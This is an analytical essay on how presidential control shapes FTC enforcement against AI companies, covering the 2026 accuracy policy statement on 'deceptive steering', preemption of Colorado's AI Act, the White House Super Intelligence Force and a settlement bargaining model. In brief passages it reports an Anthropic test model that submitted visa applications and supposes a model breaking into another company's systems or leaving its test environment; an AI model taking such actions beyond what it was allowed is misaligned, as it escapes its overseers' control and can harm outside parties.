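In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan, which recommends dozens of measures to speed up the development and use of AI. The plan calls for a review of all FTC investigations that began under the previous administration, to make sure that they do not rely on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". It applies the same test to the FTC's final orders, consent orders and court injunctions, and asks the agency to seek to have any that fail changed or set aside.

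The plan comes much closer to directing individual cases than Executive Order 14215 does. It covers a limited group of existing investigations and orders, so although it names no company, FTC staff could easily list the companies that stood to benefit.

The test also differs from the law the FTC enforces. The FTC can weigh innovation as a benefit in an unfairness case, but deception law has no such balancing. A company that lied about its chatbot has broken the law even if an order against it would slow the company down. The plan therefore gives the FTC a reason to drop a deception case even if the deception took place.

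The FTC has more freedom with existing orders, which it may reopen in the public interest. In December 2025, it used that power to cancel its order against Rytr, an AI writing service.

The instruction can only reduce enforcement, since it does not require the FTC to reopen investigations that the previous administration closed too early. It also does not apply to investigations that began after Trump took office, so OpenAI and Anthropic cannot rely on it directly in the 2026 investigation. They could still argue that the same test should apply to new cases, and commissioners who want to follow the President's priorities may be persuaded.

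### From an executive order to an FTC statement

On December 11, 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, mainly to stop states from regulating AI in ways the administration considers burdensome. He directed the FTC's chairman to issue a policy statement within 90 days, in consultation with David Sacks, the President's special adviser on AI. The statement had to explain when the FTC Act's ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models".

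The order settled much of the answer in advance by directing the chairman to explain when such laws are preempted, rather than whether they are. It also cited as an example a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that, according to Trump, might force AI models to produce false results.

Trump's order used the word "shall", while earlier Presidents who told the FTC what they wanted had generally phrased it as a request. In a 2021 order on competition, President Biden "encouraged" the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, to consider rules against noncompete clauses, which stop workers from joining a competitor. The request worked because Khan already wanted the rule, and the FTC adopted a ban in 2024.

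The 90 days ended on March 11, 2026, which some accounts wrongly give as the date of the statement. The FTC published a proposed version on July 1, sixteen weeks late, and invited comments until July 31, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

July 1 was two days after the decision in Slaughter, but the ruling probably had little to do with the statement. The FTC must have begun the work earlier, and both remaining commissioners were Republicans. Chairman Andrew Ferguson had defended Trump's authority to fire their Democratic colleagues. The missed deadline is more informative, because the FTC was late in carrying out a direct command from the President even with a sympathetic chairman and no opposition on the Commission.

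The FTC's statement adopted the President's policy goals as well as his question. It repeated the aim of a single, light national framework for AI in place of fifty different state systems, as the law firm Reed Smith noted in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). That goal may be sensible, but it does not come from Section 5, which has coexisted with state consumer protection laws for decades.

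### The theory of deceptive steering

The FTC argues that AI companies have for years presented their products, openly or by implication, as tools that give the best and most reliable answer they can within technical and financial limits. It quoted the companies' own marketing to support this, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). If a company then designs its system to pursue another goal at the expense of accuracy without telling users, the FTC believes it may have deceived them. The agency calls this "steering".

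Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants and advertises it as the most accurate available. In testing, the developer finds that the software recommends fewer women than men. The developer adjusts the rankings to reduce the gap because it fears liability under Colorado's law, but does not tell customers. Under the FTC's theory, an employer who bought the software for its accuracy did not get what the developer promised.

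The FTC wrote in the summary of its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that steering an AI system can be deceptive even when the company is trying to comply with a state law.

A company can avoid the problem through disclosure, but it would have to tell users repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what they asked for and would otherwise expect. A sentence deep in the terms of service would presumably not be enough. The law firm BCLP observed in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) that the FTC emphasized disclosure and did not ban such steering outright.

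The FTC treats ordinary errors differently. It attributes hallucinations, the confident false statements that AI models sometimes produce, to limits of technology and resources. According to *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), from the legal blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the agency does not regard hallucinations by themselves as a problem under Section 5. A company could still face a deception case for advertising a false error rate.

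This exception is easier to defend than it first appears, because most users know that chatbots make mistakes, and many products carry a warning, but users can't detect an undisclosed, deliberate adjustment. Still, the boundary is less clear than the FTC suggests. Errors reflect a developer's choices as well as a model's limits, since the developer decides how much to spend on testing and whether to release a model that still makes many errors. Those choices probably cause more wrong answers than any state law does.

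The theory has other problems. Deception law generally ignores puffery, meaning vague praise that no reasonable buyer takes literally, and much AI marketing is puffery. To win a case over a slogan about helpful answers, the FTC would have to show that users understood it as a promise that the company had put no other goal ahead of accuracy. It is also unclear what a "truthful output" is when a system makes predictions. When hiring software ranks an applicant, no one yet knows whether she will be good at the job. A model trained on past hiring decisions may also rank women lower because managers did, and adjusting it could then make it more accurate.

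Selective enforcement is a greater risk. Every developer shapes what its models say, such as by training them to be polite, to avoid partisan opinions or to withhold instructions for making weapons. Users can see a refusal, so it is hard to call deceptive, but they can't see many of the other choices. An administration that dislikes a chatbot's answers could investigate its developer and ignore a friendlier company that shapes its model just as heavily. Because the theory covers so much ordinary design work, the commissioners' choice of targets would matter more than usual.

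The law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) advised companies to check that their public claims about accuracy match what a model is designed to do, and to document decisions about competing objectives. The advice is sensible, but FTC staff can demand such documents in an investigation, and a memo explaining why a developer gave up some accuracy for another goal would be good evidence of deliberate steering.

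The FTC's reasoning could also matter in the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. If general marketing can imply a promise of accuracy, it can also imply a promise of safety. FTC staff could argue that a developer that presents itself as careful has implied that its models will stay inside their test environments. The White House ordered the FTC statement to protect AI companies from state laws, but the statement could make it easier to bring a federal case against them.

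### The claim that federal law overrides state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can include a clause in a statute to displace state laws on the same subject, but the FTC Act has no general clause of this kind. The FTC therefore relies on implied preemption, in which a court finds that a state law conflicts with a federal one. The laws conflict if nobody can obey both, or if the state law is an obstacle to Congress's goals.

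In the proposed statement, the FTC singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. As first passed in 2024, the act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as those on hiring, loans and housing. Colorado has since revised it. The FTC fears that a company might make its system less accurate to avoid liability for disparate impact. Disparate impact means worse results for one group, even without intent to discriminate. In the agency's view, such a state law is invalid to the extent it conflicts with Section 5.

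The option of disclosure weakens this claim considerably. A company could obey both laws if it can adjust its model to satisfy Colorado and satisfy the FTC by telling users about the adjustment. The FTC would then have to argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purposes of the FTC Act. It could say Congress wanted consumers to get the product they were promised, and constant warnings are a poor substitute for an accurate answer. But Section 5 forbids deception and does not require products to be accurate, so a court may not find that purpose in the statute.

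Courts have also been skeptical when agencies announce that their own statutes preempt state law. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's declaration that its approval of a drug label overrode state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. One reason was that the agency had reversed its earlier position without giving states a chance to comment. That may be why the FTC asked for public comments, which BCLP called a curious step for a policy statement. In 1990, a federal appeals court struck down an FTC rule that would have overridden state restrictions on optometrists, holding that the FTC Act does not give the agency authority over a state acting as a sovereign. The FTC can try to distinguish that case by saying it intends to act against companies, not Colorado.

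The statement does not repeal any state law. BCLP described policy statements as normally the least binding form of guidance an agency issues, and making this one final does not change that. A later Commission can withdraw it, and judges can ignore it. It will matter mainly in lawsuits, including the Justice Department's own suits against state AI laws, where a company or the government can cite the FTC's view.

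Until the courts decide, Colorado may sue a developer that sells there if it does nothing about unequal results, and the FTC may accuse the developer of deception if it corrects them without disclosing it. The federal risk is smaller at first, because a first FTC case would usually end in an order rather than a fine.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The one-page accord has no penalties or timetable. News of the FTC's investigation came a day later, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* for Semafor.

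On October 4, Trump named four officials to lead an AI task force, which he called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The wider membership includes the Vice President, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026).

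The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority or budget, as *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out. Congress did not create it, so it cannot issue subpoenas, make binding rules or fine anyone. It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study from the President's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and control of AI models and accountability for them.

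That week the four leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael is to build a system through which companies report hacks and other incidents to the government. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

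The task force has no legal powers of its own, so it depends on those of its members. Clayton's office gathers and coordinates intelligence, Kupor's manages federal employees, and Michael's department can offer or withhold military contracts. Only Ferguson's agency enforces consumer protection law against private companies, and his name on the warning made it more credible.

The FTC's powers do not closely match the warning, so a company could anger the task force without breaking any law that Ferguson enforces. Section 5 does not require companies to notify the government of an incident. If a developer waited two months before reporting that its model had broken into another company's systems, the FTC would have to show that the delay deceived consumers or caused them substantial injury.

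### The FTC chairman's two roles

Ferguson now helps coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies while his agency investigates two of them. An FTC chairman has served on a presidential task force before. In 2006, President George W. Bush created one on identity theft, with the Attorney General as chairman and FTC chairman Deborah Platt Majoras as co-chair. The FTC had useful expertise, and there was little reason to think the work compromised its cases. But that task force dealt with a crime that strangers commit against consumers, while the Super Intelligence Force deals with a small number of companies and depends on their voluntary cooperation.

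This could influence the investigation in either direction. The administration wants the accord to succeed, and a lawsuit against a company that signed it would suggest that voluntary promises had failed, so Ferguson might prefer a quiet settlement or no case at all. The task force could also use the investigation as leverage by hinting to a company that cooperating more would help it at the FTC. If the company resisted, a lawsuit would become more likely for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

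The dual role may also make companies less candid. The task force wants early warnings about dangerous behavior by AI models, and a developer that sends one may wonder whether FTC staff will read it. Lawyers usually advise a company under investigation to say as little as possible. Clear limits on sharing incident reports with the FTC would help, but would also keep useful evidence from its investigators.

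Ferguson's public comments could cause a separate legal problem, because he would help to judge any in-house case. In Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC (1970), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order because, while the case was pending, the chairman had given a speech that appeared to prejudge it. The October warning was too general to justify disqualifying Ferguson. If he spoke similarly about a specific incident at Anthropic, the company would have a better argument for disqualifying him, and the FTC would have more reason to sue in federal court, where he would not judge the case.

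Ferguson does not seem reluctant to do this work. He told MLex (2026) in June that Trump had asked him, as FTC chairman, to join the government's general anti-fraud work, and that this and his FTC duties "dovetail nicely". He said he was sleeping less because of the extra work, but that it had not affected the FTC's own cases. In April, the FTC opened its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) to a Senate committee by calling itself the "Trump-Vance FTC" and presenting its work as a contribution to the administration's achievements. Democrats at that hearing pressed Ferguson and Meador on whether they would enforce the law independently, as Lima-Strong (2026) reported in *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*.

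Ferguson agrees with the President, so when the FTC does what the White House asked, it is hard to tell whether he followed an instruction or did what he already wanted to do. A case in which they disagreed would provide clearer evidence. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027, and its report is supposed to define the federal government's responsibility for AI. If the report recommends leniency toward companies that signed the accord while FTC staff recommend suing one of them, Ferguson will have to choose between his own staff's recommendation and that of a task force he helped to lead.

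## Where presidential control can change the outcome of an investigation

If Ferguson has to choose between his staff and the task force, it will probably be when the Commission votes on whether to sue. By then officials will have made many smaller decisions, several of which can weaken or end a case. The President has the most influence over decisions that the public cannot see and courts cannot review, and most of them are decisions to do less.

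The table lists the usual steps in an FTC consumer protection case.

| Step | Who decides | Does the public learn of it? | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an investigation | Senior staff or the commissioners | Usually not | Almost never |
| Sending a CID | Any commissioner, under a resolution the Commission has passed | Usually not | Only if the FTC asks a judge to enforce it |
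| Ruling on a petition to narrow or cancel a CID | The commissioners | Yes, except for confidential details | Only if the FTC then asks a judge to enforce the CID |
| Recommending what to do | Staff lawyers and economists | No | No |
| Closing the investigation | Senior staff or the commissioners | Only if the FTC or the company announces it | Almost never |
| Settling | Staff negotiate, and the commissioners vote | Once the commissioners accept the deal | No for an administrative settlement; a judge must approve one filed in court |
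| Issuing a complaint | The commissioners | Yes | Rarely before the case ends |
| In-house trial | An administrative law judge, then the commissioners | Mostly | Yes, if the company loses |
| Trial in federal court | A federal judge | Mostly | Yes, either side can appeal |
| Changing an order | The commissioners, or a judge for a court order | Yes | Rarely, if the Commission relaxes its own order |

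### Opening a case and demanding documents

Presidents have always been able to ask the FTC for an investigation. The 1914 FTC Act let the President direct the agency to investigate antitrust violations, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023) lists a presidential request first among the ways any FTC inquiry may begin. Senior staff can also open an inquiry without a Commission vote. They include Mufarrige, the head of consumer protection and the President's nominee for the Commission. Since the *Slaughter* ruling, a commissioner who refuses a President's request risks dismissal.

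Before anyone can send a CID, the commissioners must pass a resolution authorizing compulsory demands. A resolution can cover a whole industry. In November 2023, the Commission approved a ten-year resolution for AI products and services. Any single commissioner can sign a CID under such a resolution, so each new CID does not need its own vote.

Answering a CID can itself be a heavy burden. The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, sent on October 14, were more than 50 pages each and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi 2026, *Scoop*, Axios). The agency also planned to make top executives testify. A President could therefore use an investigation to pressure a company without intending to bring a case.

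The recipient of an FTC demand for documents must meet agency staff within 14 days to discuss how it will comply. Senior staff may then narrow the demand or extend the deadline without a vote. Such concessions are normal, because staff often ask at first for more than they can use. But the concessions are also a discreet way to help a company, since outsiders rarely learn which documents the FTC stopped asking for.

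Neglect can have a similar effect. If FTC staff send a company nothing in writing for twelve months, the company no longer has to preserve evidence for the investigation, which can make the case much harder to prove even if no one has decided to close it.

A company that cannot reach an agreement with the staff can file a petition to quash within 20 days of receiving the CID, asking the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. The commissioners have 40 days to rule. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the deadline to file would have been about November 3, unless the staff extended it. The FTC publishes petitions and rulings, which often deters companies from filing because a petition reveals the investigation. Publishing them also makes a petition a poor way for the White House to do a company a favor, because the commissioners would have to cancel a reasonable demand in public.

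If a company loses its petition and still refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the CID, and judges seldom side with the company. In United States v. Morton Salt Co. (1950), the Supreme Court held that the FTC may investigate on mere suspicion, or "even just because it wants assurance" that a company is obeying the law. The demand must be within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry. A politically motivated CID can easily meet that standard, although some targets have sued, claiming that the FTC was retaliating against their speech.

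### The staff's recommendation and the decision to close

After gathering evidence, the staff lawyers write a memo recommending a lawsuit, a settlement or no action. FTC economists usually write their own. The commissioners can reject this advice, and they did so before presidential control was an issue. In 2012, staff lawyers recommended suing Google over some of its business practices, while the economists advised against it. The commissioners closed the main part of the investigation in January 2013 without suing. The public learned of the lawyers' advice two years later, when the FTC accidentally gave half of their memo to The Wall Street Journal.

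The Google case shows why it would be hard to prove that the White House had interfered. Honest commissioners may disagree with their staff, and the documents that could reveal an improper reason for closing a case are confidential. A President who wanted to stop an investigation might not even need to contact the commissioners. Staff who expect the commissioners to reject a lawsuit may recommend a weaker settlement or move on to other work.

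Senior FTC staff can close some investigations themselves. The agency may reopen a closed case at any time if circumstances warrant it, so a company whose case is closed because a President favors it has no guarantee that the case will stay closed under the next President.

### Why courts rarely review a decision not to sue

The leading case on an agency's refusal to enforce the law is Heckler v. Chaney (1985). Prisoners facing execution in Texas and Oklahoma argued that the drugs used for lethal injection were not federally approved for that purpose, and sued the Food and Drug Administration when it refused to act. The Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Justice William Rehnquist explained that an agency has to weigh its resources, priorities and chances of winning, and that judges are poorly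 placed to do this. He added that an agency that declines to act is generally not coercing anyone.

These reasons are convincing when an agency has too many cases and too few lawyers. They are weaker when the agency drops a strong case as a favor to an ally of the President, but a court will seldom get far enough to learn why the agency dropped the case.

The Supreme Court left room for exceptions. Congress can specify by statute when an agency must act, and a court might intervene if an agency adopted a policy "so extreme as to amount to an abdication of its statutory responsibilities". Neither exception would help much against the FTC. The FTC Act lets the commissioners judge whether a case is in the public interest, and an agency that still brings some AI cases has not abandoned its duties.

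A person who wants to sue also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court can remedy. In United States v. Texas (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states lacked standing to make the federal government arrest more immigrants. A customer who believed an AI developer had lied would probably face the same problem if they tried to force the FTC to act. Consumers cannot sue the developer under Section 5 either, because only the FTC can enforce it. They may have claims under state law.

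Voters can't judge the President for ending an investigation they never knew about. This weakens the argument, which the U.S. Supreme Court accepted in Slaughter, that presidential control lets voters hold someone responsible for an agency's mistakes. The argument works reasonably well for a lawsuit the FTC files.

### What happens once the FTC files a case

A company has more protection once the FTC issues a complaint, but it usually has to wait for that protection. In 1973, the FTC accused eight large oil companies of anticompetitive conduct. Standard Oil of California argued that the agency lacked enough evidence and had acted under political pressure over gasoline shortages. In FTC v. Standard Oil Co. of California (1980), the Supreme Court held that the company could not challenge the complaint in court until the in-house case had ended, and that the expense of defending itself did not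 justify earlier review. The FTC dropped the case in 1981, eight years after it began.

In Axon Enterprise v. FTC (2023), the Court allowed an exception for claims that the FTC's in-house process is unconstitutional. Axon, a maker of police body cameras, objected that the agency's administrative law judges had too much protection from dismissal and that the agency acted as both prosecutor and judge. The Court held that a company may take such claims to a federal district court immediately, because a later appeal could not undo the harm of having gone through an unlawful proceeding.

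An AI developer could use Axon to challenge the structure of an in-house case. Axon would be less useful for a claim that the White House had demanded the particular complaint, because Standard Oil alleged something similar. The developer would probably have to defend the case first and raise the claim of political pressure on appeal.

During an in-house FTC trial, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous Rules* (2026) forbids anyone outside the agency to discuss the merits privately with the administrative law judge or a commissioner deciding the case. A commissioner who receives a forbidden message must turn it over so that the FTC can put the relevant parts on the public record. But the ban begins only when the Commission votes to issue the complaint, and it does not cover earlier conversations about whether to investigate or sue, or later ones about accepting a settlement. The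 White House could therefore urge the commissioners to bring a case and later urge them to settle it without breaking this rule.

A federal appeals court held in Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee (1993) that a similar ban in federal administrative law covers the President and White House staff. Even the Myers decision, which the majority in Slaughter relied on, suggested that a President could not properly control how an executive official judged a particular case. But it added that the President could later treat the official's ruling as a reason to fire them, which a commissioner judging an AI company would know before voting.

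Improper pressure can undo an FTC victory. In Pillsbury Co. v. FTC (1966), an appeals court set aside an FTC order because senators had closely questioned the chairman about his interpretation of the law in a case he still had to decide. A company that lost before the Commission could make a similar argument about pressure from the President. But if the Commission dismissed the complaint under pressure, there would be no losing company to appeal, because the right to seek review belongs to a company that is subject to an order, as the FTC explains in its memo on enforcement.

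In federal court, the President does not control the judge but can still affect the FTC's side of the case. The agency can withdraw a lawsuit without permission until the company files an answer or asks for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. After that, the agency needs consent from either the company or the judge, and the company will usually agree.

The President can therefore stop a case much more easily than win one. White House opposition can keep the FTC from bringing a case to court even when the evidence is strong. White House support may get a case with poor evidence to court, but a judge can still rule for the company.

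### The Justice Department's older role

The President had some control over FTC penalty cases long before Slaughter. Since the 1970s, the FTC has had to notify the Attorney General before suing for civil penalties. The Justice Department then has 45 days to take the case. If it does, its lawyers run the lawsuit and decide how to settle it. Otherwise, the FTC can sue on its own.

In its largest privacy case, the FTC concluded that Facebook had broken a 2012 consent order and negotiated a $5 billion penalty. The Justice Department filed the complaint and settlement in federal court in July 2019, and a judge approved the deal the following year.

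Before 2026, the Attorney General could take over an FTC penalty case and settle it for very little, but if the Attorney General ignored the case, the FTC could still sue on its own. The President can now prevent this by threatening to fire commissioners who go ahead.

The Justice Department would probably play a small part in a first case against OpenAI or Anthropic, because the FTC can seek an injunction or consumer refunds through its own lawyers. The department would matter more later, if a company broke its consent order and the FTC wanted a fine. The Solicitor General, the government's chief lawyer in the Supreme Court, also normally represents the FTC there, so an administration that disliked one of the agency's legal theories could decline to defend it at that stage.

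### What the Commission loses when one party holds every seat

Geoffrey Manne (2016), a law and economics scholar who wanted tighter limits on the FTC, told a House subcommittee that courts do little to restrain the agency because companies so often settle. He thought commissioners and the FTC's economists could partly make up for this by restraining the agency from inside. Manne was worried about too much enforcement, but his argument also applies to too little, because the views of the other commissioners matter more when few cases reach a judge.

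Minority commissioners can explain publicly what is wrong with a decision. When the FTC approved the Facebook settlement by three votes to two, the two Democrats, Slaughter and Rohit Chopra, published dissents arguing that the settlement did too little to change Facebook's business and let its executives off too easily. Readers therefore had a detailed criticism from people who had seen the evidence. When Democrats led the agency under President Biden, Republican commissioner Christine Wilson likewise warned in a speech about the dangers of "unchecked FTC rulemaking."

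A dissent is less useful when the majority decides to do nothing. Commissioners must keep investigations confidential unless the Commission agrees to disclose them, so a minority member can't announce that the chairman has dropped an inquiry into a friendly company. Even so, the chairman has to expect that someone from the other party will read the file. Any commissioner can also make the majority discuss a proposal at a meeting instead of deciding it by written vote.

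Congress also loses a source of information, because minority commissioners testify at hearings and know which questions would embarrass the chairman. Congressional committees can demand confidential FTC records, but they have to know what to request. When Democrats take control of Congress in January, they will be able to subpoena the FTC, which will partly make up for having no Democrats at the agency, but they will still learn of many decisions only after the fact.

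The Commission has lacked minority-party members before. Wilson, its last Republican at the time, resigned in early 2023 in protest at Lina Khan's leadership, and only Democrats served until two Republicans arrived about a year later. Around the time Wilson left, Elyse Dorsey complained in *Partisan Enforcement and Increasing Uncertainty at the FTC* that the agency was already becoming more partisan. But the law still protected those Democrats from dismissal, so any of them could have voted against a case Biden wanted. Today's commissioners also have no colleagues from the other party, but they lack that protection.

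Ferguson and Meador might still disagree, which would block a complaint. But under the FTC's rules, a commissioner who withdraws from a case does not count toward the quorum, the number of members needed to act. If Ferguson withdrew from the AI investigation because of his work on the task force, and Mufarrige had not yet taken office, Meador alone could decide whether to sue.

### How the White House changes the price of a settlement

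Since most companies settle, presidential control may matter most in negotiations that never reach a judge. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), an agreement becomes public only if the commissioners accept it. If they rejected a strict settlement because the White House objected, the public might never learn that the company had been willing to sign it.

A simple model shows how the President can affect the terms even without contacting anyone. Suppose that a company refuses to settle. The FTC then sues with probability p. If it sues, the company spends c on its defense and has a probability q of losing the case, which would cost it L. A company that cares only about its average cost will therefore pay at most

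p(qL + c)

to settle. "Pay" here includes the expense of obeying an order as well as any money that changes hands. In a first case, L would consist mostly of changes to the product, outside audits and lost sales.

For illustration, if q is 0.5, L is $100 million and c is $10 million, a lawsuit would cost a hypothetical company $60 million on average. If there were a 60 percent chance that the FTC would sue, the company would pay up to $36 million to settle.

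The FTC also has a minimum acceptable settlement. If a case would cost the agency $5 million and it values a victory as much as the company fears a defeat, a lawsuit is worth $45 million to the FTC on average. The agency should then accept any settlement worth more than p times that amount.

| White House position (illustrative) | Chance of a lawsuit, p | Most the company will pay | Least the FTC will accept |
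|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out of the case | 0.6 | $36 million | $27 million |
| May have the case dropped | 0.3 | $18 million | $13.5 million |
| Backs the case | 0.9 | $54 million | $40.5 million |

The evidence is the same in all three rows. If p stayed the same, the FTC's chance of winning would have to fall from 50 percent to 20 percent to cut the company's maximum from $36 million to $18 million, or rise to 80 percent to increase it to $54 million. In this example, the President's attitude affects the company's maximum as much as a large change in the strength of the case.

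In the model, a company that could use political influence to reduce the chance of a lawsuit from 60 to 30 percent would save up to $18 million, so spending almost that much on lobbying would be worthwhile. A company could also lobby an independent FTC, but it would have to persuade several commissioners whom the President could not fire.

A settlement is possible in every row, because the company's maximum is always higher than the FTC's minimum. Negotiations can fail, however, when the two sides disagree about what the President will do. Suppose the company believes it has friends in the White House and puts the chance of a lawsuit at 30 percent, while FTC staff put it at 60 percent. The company will offer no more than $18 million and the staff will want at least $27 million, so they will not reach a deal. The case will then probably end without any public action if the company has judged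 the White House correctly, or in a lawsuit if it has overestimated its influence.

The opposite mistake makes a settlement easier. A company that fears a hostile President may put the chance of a lawsuit at 90 percent and pay up to $54 million, even if the evidence is weak or the staff would have taken half as much. Outsiders can learn little from such a settlement about whether the company broke the law.

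### Orders that a later President can have lifted

A consent order can outlast the President whose appointees approved it, but the next President's appointees can change it. Lawyers at the firm Wiley observed in Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* that greater presidential control makes enforcement more responsive to changes of administration. A company deciding in 2026 whether to sign an order therefore has to consider who might be President in 2029 and 2033.

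Suppose, again for illustration, that obeying an order would cost $50 million, spread evenly over 20 years, and that the FTC has a 40 percent chance of canceling the order after ten years. The first ten years cost $25 million. The second ten have a 60 percent chance of costing another $25 million, or $15 million on average. The expected cost is therefore $40 million, a fifth less than the full $50 million. The calculation ignores interest, which would make the later years matter less.

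This discount could make a settlement look tougher to the public than it is. A company willing to pay $36 million could accept an order that would cost $45 million over its full term, because it is counting on a future Commission to lift the terms and expects to pay only four-fifths of that amount.

However, the discount also applies to any order the company would face if it lost an in-house trial, since the Commission could cancel that order too. If L consisted entirely of such an order, its expected cost would fall from $100 million to $80 million, and the most the company would pay at p = 0.6 would fall from $36 million to $30 million. It would then accept an order with a full cost of at most $37.5 million. The prospect of cancellation helps the FTC win stricter terms mainly when the alternative is a federal court injunction, which only a judge can lift.

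Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requests to reopen* (2024), a company that wants the Commission to cancel an order must make a public request supported by sworn statements of specific facts, and the public normally has 30 days to comment.

The FTC cancelled the Rytr order in 2025, which shows that it will sometimes act on a new administration's priorities, but it does not grant every request to change an order. In June 2025, Scott Zuckerman, who ran the phone surveillance company SpyFone, asked the FTC to cancel or relax a consent order that bound him and his company. Ferguson and Meador refused. Their refusal is weak evidence of how they would treat a leading AI developer, though, because few people in politics want to defend secret phone surveillance.

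A later Commission can also try to make an order stricter, as the FTC did in May 2023 when it proposed new limits on how Facebook's parent company, Meta, could use children's data. Some orders are too short for later changes to matter much. One that the FTC proposed in December 2025, on agreements that stop businesses from hiring another company's workers, would last only ten years. In the example above, it would expire on the date when a friendly Commission might have canceled the longer order.

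A later administration can also leave an order in place and stop enforcing it. The staff could accept compliance reports with little detail, or the commissioners could decline to seek penalties when the company violates the order. Under Heckler v. Chaney, a court would be unlikely to intervene. However, a stricter Commission might later seek penalties for violations still within the time limit.

### Costs the model leaves out

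The model doesn't account for the effects of publicity. Customers may leave a company when the FTC sues it, even if the company later wins, and investors may worry about what the trial will reveal. A company would pay more for a quiet settlement to avoid these losses. But a settlement also attracts attention, and the FTC's published complaint can help states and private plaintiffs prepare their own lawsuits. A developer that already faces several such suits might fight the FTC mainly to avoid helping the other plaintiffs.

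Government contracts could matter even more. In mid-2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, twice the loss assumed in the example. A company that hoped to win or keep such work might accept a settlement well above the model's maximum to stay on good terms with the administration. The White House might also tell the FTC to be lenient with a supplier the military needs. In the model, the FTC case is a separate dispute, but a President who controls both the FTC and the Pentagon can bargain over the case and the contracts together.

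## What became of the FTC's AI cases from 2023 to 2026

The FTC pursued AI companies under both Biden and Trump, so its record gives some idea of which cases the new leadership kept. Most cases involved small businesses that lied about what their products could do, and these generally ended in orders. The few about an AI product's design or its effects on children have fared much worse. The table lists the main cases and studies and their results as of early December 2026.

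| Company | Opened or filed | Theory | Result | Commission vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBA Machine, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders | June to September 2024 | False promises of income from "AI-powered" online stores | Orders in 2025 banning them from selling business opportunities | 5–0 for each complaint |
| DoNotPay | September 2024 | False claims about an AI legal service | Order: $193,000 and a notice to customers | 5–0 |
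| Workado | April 2025 | Unsupported accuracy claims for a tool that detects AI writing | Order against unsupported claims | 3–0 |
| Air AI | August 2025 | False claims about earnings, refunds and performance | Settlement: ban and $18 million judgment, with $50,000 to pay | 2–0 for the settlement |
| Cox Media Group and two partners | May 2026 | False claims about an AI advertising service | Orders: $930,000 | 2–0 |
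| Rytr | September 2024 | Tool could produce fake reviews | Order, which the FTC canceled in December 2025 | 3–2 for the complaint, 2–0 to cancel |
| Snap | Referred January 2025 | Chatbot's risks to young users | No public lawsuit | 3–0, two absent |
| OpenAI | By July 2023 | Possible harm to reputations, privacy and data security | No public result | None announced |
| Five cloud and AI companies | January 2024 | Study of partnerships | Staff report in January 2025 | 3–0 to begin |
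| Seven chatbot companies | September 2025 | Study of effects on children | Open, no report yet | 3–0 to begin |

Several of these cases belonged to Operation AI Comply, a group of cases that Lina Khan's FTC announced in September 2024. Khan said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books", according to Claims Journal's *FTC Announces Crackdown on Deceptive AI Claims, Schemes* (2024). Most of the group were ordinary fraud cases. For example, Ecommerce Empire Builders charged almost $2,000 for training or tens of thousands of dollars for a ready-made online store, and told customers they could make millions. Commissioners from both parties voted for every case in the group except the one against Rytr.

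### Rytr

Rytr sells writing software with more than 40 tools for producing text such as emails, song lyrics and job descriptions. One tool wrote product reviews from a few keywords. The FTC alleged that it added specific details unrelated to the user's input, and that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews.

The FTC accused Rytr of giving users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive consumers, and of acting unfairly by offering a service that could generate reviews without regard for their accuracy. Rytr settled and agreed not to sell any service for generating reviews. The Commission's three Democrats, Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya, approved the complaint in September 2024 over the dissents of two Republicans, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak. The order became final in December.

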